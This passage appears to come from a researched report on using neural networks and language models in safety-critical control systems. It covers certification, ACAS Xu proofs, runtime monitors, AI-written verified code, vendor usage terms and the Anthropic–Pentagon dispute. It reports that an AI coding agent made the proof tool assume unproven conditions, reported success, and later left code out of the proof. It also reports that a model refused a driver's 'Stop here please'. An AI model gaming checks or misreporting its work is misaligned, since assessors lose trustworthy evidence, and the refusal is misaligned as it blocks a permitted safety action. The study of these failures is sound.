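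3. An operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the network has to work. The company sets a range for each one, such as distance, brightness and the blur that vibration causes, and records how the ranges depend on each other.
4. Requirements for the data, such as where each picture came from, how accurately people labelled it and whether the pictures represent the whole domain.
5. Three separate sets of pictures, for training, for validation during development, and for the final test.
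6. Test results, with a numerical limit on how much worse the network might perform on new pictures.
7. Evidence that the network still behaves the same after the company moves it to the aircraft's computer.

In machine learning, data largely take the place of the detailed requirements used in ordinary software. If the training pictures include no snow, the network in effect has no requirement for snow, even if the written documents contain one. Keeping the training and test sets separate is just as important. If pictures from one landing appear in both, a good score may only show that the network reproduces what it has already seen.

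The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on a method of compliance for a small neural network in a tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaced a slow algorithm. As evidence, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. The three people who describe the case, one of whom works for Collins, call it proof that existing processes can certify machine learning.

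It is proof only for an easy case. The tool is rated level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice and a bad recommendation would do little harm. DO-178C does not require code coverage to be measured at level D, so one of the main objections to neural networks did not arise.

The FAA is also dissatisfied with the draft industry standard, which it thinks concentrates on the development process at the expense of the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, including the expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much a small change in the input changes the output. This reverses the usual approach to software, in which regulators accept a strict process because they can't measure the result. The demand is reasonable, but measurement has limits. Demonstrating even the target for a major failure condition, the worst that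 level C covers, would take 460,000 failure-free hours.

### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

For some networks, mathematical proof can cover every input in a given range. The best-known example is an early version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its advice came from a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks, totalling under three megabytes, to imitate the table.

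Each network has 300 artificial neurons, and each neuron either passes on its result or outputs zero. For any one combination of these cases, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can in principle check exactly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that treats a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary.

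The solver checked the networks for ten properties that they ought to have. One was that a network must not report that the way is clear if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The solver proved this for all 42 networks it checked. For a different property, it found an input for which one network gave advice that it should not have given. A tester might have taken a long time to find that input.

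Each of these proofs covers the advice given at one moment, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studied the whole encounter and found cases in which the aircraft collided, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line. The earlier proofs were still correct, but they did not cover the most important property, which is that the aircraft do not collide at any point in the encounter.

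The ACAS Xu networks are also unusually easy to specify. Each has only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so an engineer can define "close and directly ahead" with a few inequalities. The runway network takes images, and nobody can define "a picture that contains a runway" in terms of pixels. A proof about that network would have to cover a weaker property, such as that slight changes in brightness don't change the answer much.

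### A monitor that can overrule the controller

Runtime assurance tries to avoid the problem by proving nothing about the network. It is the second situation in TR 5469, in which an ordinary safety function protects people from AI-controlled equipment. Lui Sha described the basic design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and the standards body ASTM has since published a version for aircraft. It works like this:

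1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action. The engineers assume that it could propose anything.
2. A simple monitor takes readings from trusted sensors and calculates the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
3. The monitor compares this with the recoverable set, which the engineers have worked out beforehand. It contains every state from which the backup can still prevent harm, even if the controller does its worst until the next check.
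4. If the machine is in the recoverable set, the controller's action goes ahead.
5. If the machine is about to leave the set, a switch cuts off the controller and hands over to a simple backup, such as full braking.
6. The controller gets control back only when the machine is well inside the set again, so that control doesn't flick back and forth.

The US Air Force has used the same idea on F-16s since 2014, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. A computer continually compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point where it could avoid the ground, the computer rolls it upright and pulls up hard. The system has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness.

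### Where a cart has to brake

If a neural network is steering a driverless cart around a warehouse and the cart heads for a wall at 10 metres per second, brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second need 10 metres to stop it. A monitor that waited until the wall was 10 metres away would brake too late. The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to act, so the network might accelerate the cart for up to 0.4 seconds, by as much as 2 metres per second every second. The distance sensor can also be wrong by half a metre.

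The switching distance allows for all of this:

d = e + vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

Here e is the sensor error, v the speed, t the delay, a the greatest acceleration and b the braking rate. The numbers are:

- sensor error: 0.5 metres
- travel during the delay: 10 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 4.16 metres, by which time the cart is moving at 10.8 metres per second
- braking: 10.8² / (2 × 5) = 11.66 metres

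The total is about 16.3 metres. The monitor must switch to the brakes if the measured distance is any shorter. The table gives the result for other speeds, and for a wet floor that halves the braking rate:

| Speed (metres per second) | Switching distance, dry floor (metres) | Switching distance, wet floor (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 51.9 | 95.2 |

A program that evaluates this formula fits on a page. Developers can trace its requirements, cover its branches with tests and prove it correct, none of which they could do for the network.

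The quality of the network still affects safety. Suppose that it drives at the wall once every 100 hours, and that the monitor, switch and brakes fail to stop the cart once in 10,000 times. The cart then hits the wall once in a million hours. If a new version of the network makes this mistake every hour, the cart hits the wall once in 10,000 hours, even with the same monitor, switch and brakes.

### A learned pilot in a real aircraft

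The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force have flown controllers trained by machine learning in the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. The team used simulation to train the controllers to fight, partly by reinforcement learning, which the draft aviation standard leaves for later. In September 2023 one controller flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

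Safety pilots were on board and could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights. The flights showed that a controller trained in simulation can fly a real fighter, but they did not measure its reliability. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with unchanged software, they would show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in five flights. The approval to fly depended on the pilots and the aircraft's other safeguards, much as the cart's safety depends on its monitor.

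### Whether a monitor lets any AI in

A trusted monitor makes it almost unnecessary to trust the cart's AI, because the cart can stop, a simple sensor can find the wall, and there is time to brake. Supporters of runtime assurance sometimes suggest that such a monitor removes the need to trust the AI at all, but the argument is much weaker if any of these conditions is missing.

A monitor needs a safe state to switch the system to. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to be able to keep flying and land. If a failure of the backup would be catastrophic, the backup must be developed to level A. That is possible, but the manufacturer then has to build a complete conventional system and can use the AI only to improve on it. The Patriot had no safe default, so a monitor would have had to solve the original problem of identifying the target correctly.

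The monitor's information also has to be right. If its formula assumes a dry floor when the floor is wet, the cart in the example can hit the wall at 7.6 metres per second. A more common difficulty is that developers use a neural network because nothing else can interpret the scene. A laser sensor can stop the cart for any object in its path without a network, but it will also stop for an empty plastic bag. If the designers avoid these false stops by letting the monitor rely on the network's classification of objects as bags, one mistake can make both the network and the monitor fail.

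If the cart's sensor has a range of only 60 metres, the formula for a wet floor limits the cart to about 15.5 metres per second, however well the network drives. Engineers can buy a better sensor or accept the lower speed. The network's good record doesn't justify a shorter margin, because the monitor is there to handle the network's failures.

Even a perfect monitor protects only against the hazards it was designed to detect. One that measures the distance to the wall will not stop the cart from taking a corner too fast and tipping its load onto a worker. The engineers could add a limit on cornering speed, and more limits as they think of other hazards, but they trust the monitor because it is simple, and each addition makes it more complex.

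## How language models perform near control systems

People use language models, the large neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, to send commands to equipment, advise the person operating it, or write control code that someone checks before use. Most US nuclear plants already use AI for advice. Vendors sell AI tools that write code and prove it correct, although most of the published evidence comes from experiments. The published examples of models that command equipment are prototypes and trials.

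Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, grade such uses by how independently the model acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A search assistant whose answers an engineer reads scores low on independence and usually on harm, while a model that changes control logic with nobody checking scores high on both.

### The same command, safe and unsafe

Suppose an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window. The machine has a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone reaching in, and it may speed up only if the curtain is clear. The command is the same whether or not someone is reaching in, so a filter that checks only the text cannot determine whether it is safe.

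Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested this with 15 commands for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. They paired each command with two machine states that required opposite answers. Four language models had to allow or deny each command, first from the text alone, then with the safety rules added, and finally with the machine state as well. A model scored a pair only if it got both answers right:

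| Model | Text only | Text and rules | Text, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The few pairs the model got right without the state were luck, because it had received the same input for the safe and dangerous cases. If it allows the command with probability q, it is right in the safe case with probability q and in the dangerous case with probability 1 − q, so on average it gets exactly one of the two right, however capable it is.

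Accuracy figures can hide a model's failure to distinguish safe cases from dangerous ones. In a larger set of 50 cases, 33 were dangerous. From the text alone, Mistral Small denied every command and was right 66% of the time, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and was right 34% of the time. Taukoor and colleagues also tried two ready-made safety filters on 28 commands that an interlock might forbid. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of them. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

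The four models are small, the researchers wrote most of the test themselves, and no machine moved during it. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the best current models would do once they had the machine's state. But the argument about missing information applies to any model. A short conventional program that applied the rules to the state was bound to get all 15 pairs right, and did, because the same rules defined the right answers. The practical remedy is to let such a program make the final decision from trusted sensor readings, and to keep the controller's own interlocks. The program also has to check at the moment of action, since somebody may reach into the machine after the model has read its state.

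Taukoor and colleagues cite a real spray-coating machine on which a language model directly changes the settings, with no safety check in between. Its designers noted that a check could be added.

### Delays in a vehicle

A command can also arrive too late. Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech, has a language model choose a script, and runs the script to control the car. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models. The last column below shows how far a car at 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, would travel during the longest delay:

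| Model | Average delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 138 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 136 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 157 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5, without transcription | 105 | 3,150 |

The slowest model works through intermediate reasoning before it answers, which improves results on many tasks but takes time. Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that these problems can occur, not as an estimate of how often they do. Newer models may well be faster, but a designer still has to plan for the longest delay, and 30 commands are too few to establish it.

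### Leaving the fast control to a conventional program

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey ways to combine a slow model with a fast machine and recommend using the model as a supervisor. For example, a model might choose the target temperature for a tank every few minutes, while a conventional controller adjusts the heater many times a second.

Engineers can then analyse the model's faults with existing control theory, treating a slow answer as a delay, a failed request as a lost message, and a wrong answer as a disturbance. After a lost message, the controller keeps the last target. If each degree of error in the target changes the heater's power by at most 2 kilowatts, and the target is never more than 5 degrees wrong, the disturbance is at most 10 kilowatts. A controller that is stable under a disturbance of that size remains stable with the model attached.

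The weak point is the assumption that the target is never more than 5 degrees wrong, because nothing in a language model limits its errors. Engineers can impose a limit by rejecting any target outside a set range, such as 60 to 80 degrees. But a stable controller can still be unsafe, because it could hold the tank steadily at 80 degrees when the contents needed 60. Keeping the last target after a lost message is also not fail-safe, because it keeps the process running.

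Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast control loop. The guarantees are strongest when the model works offline and engineers verify the result, and weakest when it drives the machine directly. Du and Chan call the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

### Advice in nuclear plants

In October 2026 IEEE Spectrum reported that AI had been offered at nearly all 94 US reactors that year and accepted at most of them, according to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product is NIVA, an assistant that the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Energy Institute among the industry bodies that helped develop it.

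These assistants mostly deal with paperwork. They search decades of operating records, research and regulations, which *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) describes as the industry's accumulated knowledge. *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum report, says that Atomic Canyon began by downloading 53 million pages of public NRC documents. A competitor, Nuclearn, helps plants prepare documents for the government and find out how they solved earlier problems. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about running a plant, even in the long term. *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (Halldale Group) reports that Nuclearn is also working with GSE Solutions to add AI to operator training simulators.

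In principles published in 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators advise developers to consider how much an AI system decides without a person. A search assistant decides relatively little, but it can still contribute to an accident. For instance, if it misses the record of an earlier valve failure, an engineer has little reason to keep looking.

Human review can also become less effective over time. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong and engineers catch nine out of ten wrong answers. They then act on one wrong answer per 1,000 answers. If months of good answers lead them to catch only half of the wrong ones, they act on five per 1,000. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system in much the same way.

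China has a more ambitious plan. On 17 July 2026, researchers presented a road map for using AI throughout the life of ADANES, an advanced nuclear system under development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI road map unveiled to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems*, 2026). ADANES is subcritical, which means its fuel cannot sustain a chain reaction without neutrons supplied by a particle accelerator. Switching off the accelerator therefore stops the chain reaction, though decay heat remains.

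The road map has one layer for "physical-system control" and another for coordinating software agents. The developer's announcement, the Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026), does not mention language models, and the test facility is still under construction. ADANES is therefore not an example of a language model running a reactor.

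Automatic control doesn't require a language model. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first for the United States.

### How a proof tool judges AI-written code

When a model writes code, engineers have time to check it before it controls a machine. One way is to have the code written in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, and check it with the proof tool GNATprove. Whoever writes the code adds conditions to it, and GNATprove tries to prove that they hold for every possible input.

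In an example from IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), a procedure replaces one character in a five-character text and requires the chosen position to lie within the text. GNATprove accepts a request to replace character 2 but rejects one to replace character 10, without running the program. CrowdStrike's attempt to read the 21st item in a list of 20 was the same kind of mistake. The result is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. The tool may also fail to prove that correct code is correct, and the author then has to supply more information or rewrite the code.

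Formal proof used to be expensive because specialists had to write the conditions and many of the intermediate steps. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, now combines them with AI in its product GNAT Foundry. In *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026), AdaCore promises that the product "proves every line". AdaCore's chief product officer, Ochem, writes in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* that AI is removing one of the remaining obstacles to making formal proof an industry standard.

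AdaCore has an obvious interest in this claim, but evidence from elsewhere supports it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a 78,000-line collection of encryption and communications software at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote nearly all of it, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 resulting conditions. For one module, the agents needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to produce a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times, though from this single comparison. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a similar process in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes specifications, programs and proofs for published algorithms, and a different proof tool checks them.

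### What the proofs missed

For most of secunet's modules, GNATprove showed that the program would not fail through mistakes such as reading outside a list, but not that it computed the right result. In a module for secure remote login, the agent put two items in the wrong order when it calculated the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had stated the correct order as a condition. The mistake was discovered when the module failed to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independently written program that follows the same standard.

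The agent also avoided some of the checks. When it could not prove certain conditions, it inserted instructions that made GNATprove assume they were true, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed and Philipp's team prohibited the practice, but the agent later left sections of code out of the proof instead. So an assessor who reads that a tool has proved every condition has to find out which conditions the agent wrote, which it assumed and which code it left out.

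Tests can have the same weakness. An AdaCore engineer asked an agent to write requirements for a piece of software and then tests based on them. The engineer meant the tests to be independent of the code but had not forbidden the agent to read it. The agent read the code, which influenced the tests. Tests written this way may repeat the code's mistakes.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written industrial control programs in simulated factories, with 100 tasks and 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. In hard cases that involved moving machinery, 65% of the runs broke a safety rule. The model had one attempt at each program and could not run it first, so these figures probably understate what a coding agent could do, although four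 methods that added checks and revisions brought no consistent improvement. The simulation has not been compared with real equipment.

One of the failed programs had passed all of its own checks. It was supposed to place a part on a receiver, and the gripper held the part until the receiver confirmed having it. The receiver could not confirm until the gripper let go, so the program waited forever. The AI had written the same misunderstanding into both the program and the conditions for checking it. Someone who knows the plant needs to write or review those conditions separately, though people make mistakes in requirements too.

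A proof may also apply to an idealised machine rather than the real one. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has used the verification tool PLCverif on its industrial controllers since 2019. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) notes that such tools check an abstract model in which numbers may have no size limit, or a larger one than on the real controller. A counter that reaches 40,000 in the model would overflow on a controller whose 16-bit numbers stop at 32,767. Even a proof with the right number sizes usually covers only the source code, not the compiler that translates it for the machine. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) notes that AI agents had built a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks and that no one was formally verifying it.

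### Task length and failure rate

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three working days for a skilled person. A model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, while a safety function at SIL 1, the lowest level, may fail dangerously at most once in ten demands.

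METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, but a safety engineer needs the failure rate for a particular job. A model with a 27-hour horizon presumably does a one-minute job correctly far more than half the time, but the horizon doesn't show whether it fails once in ten such jobs or once in 10,000. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also describes the tasks as "self-contained and well-specified", whereas an emergency in a plant may involve a stuck valve and conflicting readings from two sensors.

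By the test-time formula, only about 46 failure-free demands would be needed to show with 99% confidence that a model meets the SIL 1 figure, provided the demands resembled real emergencies. But SIL 1 also requires development methods that do not suit a trained network. So a model could be good enough for a job even if its owner has no accepted way to show it.

GPT-5.5's score of 84% for writing code measures how often its programs completed simulated tasks. It can't be used as a failure rate for any one program in service, because software failures are systematic.

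### Wrong answers that look normal

Fail-safe design works best when a failure looks different from normal operation. A broken sensor wire gives a current of zero, and a frozen computer stops resetting its watchdog timer. But a language model that allows a command sends the same signal whether or not it was right to allow it.

In one of the Talk2Drive tests, a researcher said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the speech recogniser returned no text. Claude Opus 4.5 still chose an action, changing to the left lane. A program could easily reject empty text, but that check would miss the error in another test, where the recogniser turned "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" into "you".

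Asking a model several times and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem either. Taukoor and colleagues put each case to the models five times. Given only the text, both Mistral models gave the same answer all five times in all 50 cases, yet neither got a single pair right. Limits on permitted values catch some mistakes, but they miss a command like "set mixer speed to 350 RPM", which is within the mixer's range but unsafe when the tank is nearly empty. Catching that mistake requires a rule and a reading of the tank level.

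Refusing to act can be unsafe. When a researcher said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. A driver therefore needs a way to brake without going through the model.

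## What AI companies forbid, and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Companies that sell AI models know that a wrong answer can look like a right one. Their terms restrict dangerous uses. Some companies ban these uses, some allow them if a person reviews the model's actions, and some leave safety to the customer. In 2026, a restriction on using AI in weapons that attack without human approval led to a legal dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense.

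### Six companies' terms

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its models to develop, buy or use weapons. They also prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include critical infrastructure, medicine, national security and the safety components of products. Customers need OpenAI's approval for any national-security, police or intelligence work, and OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some rules. Customers who use OpenAI's agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are responsible under its *Service terms* (2026) for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences.

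Nvidia's main software licence does not forbid use in a "Critical Application", meaning one whose use or failure could result in injury, death or catastrophic damage. Its examples include aircraft electronics, military systems and life support. Nvidia has not tested or certified the software for these uses, and the licence makes the customer "solely responsible" for adding enough safety and redundancy. Separate terms cover generative models, including language models. The licence's last page is dated 7 May 2025, probably a misprint for 2026, because a stray link on the first page carries a time stamp from 7 May 2026.

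In 2025, the terms of Google, Meta and Microsoft covered much the same range of uses. Google's general cloud terms banned "High Risk Activities", a term used in the 1996 Java licence. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models banned military and nuclear applications, along with operating critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery, though in November 2024 Meta had announced an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors. Microsoft stated that it had not designed its online services for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Customers who used them that way anyway had to make their own systems fail-safe, so that people would remain reasonably safe if the service failed. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services also required human oversight of decisions that could injure someone.

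Anthropic has described its usage policy as a list of applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The rules vary by customer, and the version for the US military allows offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

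| Terms | Banned | Allowed with human review | Left to the customer | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Weapons, unless OpenAI grants an exception | High-stakes actions in infrastructure, medicine, national security and similar areas | Choosing suitable oversight for agents | Misuse for weapons, both for the rest |
| Nvidia, software licence | None of these uses | No such rule | Any use that could kill or injure | Unreliability |
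| Google Cloud, 2025 | Uses that could kill or injure | No such rule | None of these uses | Both |
| Anthropic, terms for the US military, January 2026 | Lethal autonomous warfare, mass surveillance of Americans | No such rule | Other military decisions | Unreliability for weapons, mainly misuse for surveillance |
| Meta, Llama 4, 2025 | Military, nuclear, infrastructure, transport and heavy machinery | No such rule | None of these uses | Both |
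| Microsoft, 2025 | None of these uses | Decisions that could injure someone | Uses in which a failure could kill, if the design allows for failure | Unreliability |

Suppose a water company wants a model to set the chlorine dose in drinking water. Google's and Meta's terms forbid this. OpenAI's require a person to review the model's decisions. Nvidia's and Microsoft's allow it if the company's engineers make the plant safe without relying on the model, for instance with a valve that physically limits the flow. Nvidia and Microsoft's approach is closest to the engineering standards, which judge the whole system rather than one product. The terms can also change while the plant is running, and OpenAI's record of changes to its usage policies has 14 entries since February 2021.

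### Unreliability or misuse

One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask whether the company would keep the restriction if its product never made a mistake. Nvidia and Microsoft would have little reason to keep theirs. But a ban on using a model to make chemical weapons would become more important, because a more reliable model would be more useful to someone trying to make them.

Many restrictions cover both failure and misuse. Nvidia refers to the "use or failure" of a system, and Meta lists heavy machinery together with guns. OpenAI places weapons between terrorism and illicit goods, which suggests a concern about misuse. Its rule on human review protects people from a model's mistakes and from decisions for which nobody is accountable.

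A restriction is evidence about reliability only if unreliability is the reason for it. OpenAI bans using its models for weapons and Nvidia's licence has no such ban, but neither fact is evidence of how well the company's software would aim.

### When a reviewer can catch a mistake

Human review is realistic when a model proposes to postpone a valve inspection and an engineer has two days to look up the valve's history. But if a model proposes 60 changes an hour and each takes three minutes to check, one operator can check only 20. The operator has to approve the other 40 without checking them or delay them.

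Some jobs leave no time for human review. The shutdown valve on the gas vessel described earlier had to close within ten seconds of the pressure passing its limit, too soon for anyone to usefully review a model's decision to close it. For such jobs, allowing a use only with human review amounts to banning it. Review would also add danger by delaying an emergency shutdown. The Air Force's rules for nuclear weapons software address this risk by requiring two human actions to launch but only one to cancel. OpenAI's policy does not distinguish between starting something dangerous and stopping it.

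Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the model. Otherwise a single fault can cause both the model and the reviewer to err, which is a common-cause failure where one of the channels is a person. Suppose a reviewer with separate instruments catches nine out of ten mistakes. If half of the mistakes come from a faulty sensor whose reading also appears on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer can't notice those and still misses a tenth of the rest, so 55% of mistakes get through instead of 10%.

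Even a good reviewer may come under pressure to stop objecting. Suppose the reviewer with separate instruments also rejects one correct proposal in 20. If 100 out of 10,000 proposals are wrong, the reviewer stops 90 of those and 495 correct ones. About 85% of the objections are mistaken, and a manager who mainly sees the delays will want fewer objections.

In *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI recognises that reviewers "may defer to system outputs", lack the time to assess them, or be unable to understand the system and intervene. It promises to consider whether a system allows real human judgment, not only whether a person is nominally involved. This standard is better than the words "human review" alone, but the document covers only national security and law enforcement.

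A company can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting known ones, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans. If reviewers catch about 45 realistic planted mistakes in a row, the company can be 99% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. OpenAI's usage policies don't require such a test.

### What the Pentagon already required

The Pentagon has its own rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. A commander may have exercised enough judgment by considering what a system might hit before switching it on in one area for an hour.

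Several of the directive's requirements would be familiar to a safety engineer. The weapon has to work as intended in realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate. Developers have to test the weapon again after changes. If it can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend bases against missile attack, such as the Patriot, are exempt from the reviews.

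The United States therefore had conditions for autonomous weapons but no ban. The conditions were mostly the Pentagon's own policy, which it could change.

### Anthropic refuses two uses

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, reached an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its restrictions on how Claude could be used applied throughout this period.

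In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On 15 January he wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In a public statement on 26 February he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably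 do".

The dispute over surveillance was mostly about what a model could do when it worked as intended. Anthropic believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. But it also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure Congress created in 2010 to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat Claude as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

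Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal documents on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

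Nuclear agencies stopped using Claude too. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used one. Judge Lin's order shows that both agencies were carrying out the president's instruction rather than judging Claude's safety.

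### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The published wording allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract also refers to the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires.

The restriction on weapons adds little, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the directive does not require human control for each attack. As a technical safeguard, OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. That would at least keep them out of weapons that must work without a connection. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

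OpenAI's later *Principles* take much the same approach as the directive. OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about what type of target a weapon may attack, for how long and in what area, but does not ask them to decide on every action it takes. OpenAI was thus willing to permit some autonomous weapons under conditions set by people, whereas Anthropic wanted to exclude them until the technology was more reliable.

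### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Legal challenges under these laws go to different courts, so the company sued in both San Francisco and Washington.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a military system or secretly subvert it, and she found that openly insisting on a contract term does not create that risk. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But a model does not change once the military has installed it, and Anthropic can neither shut it down nor see what the military asks it. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contractual promises. The Pentagon also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

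Lin also found faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company. The Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would fail. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down the label and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

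The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance such risks.

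| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
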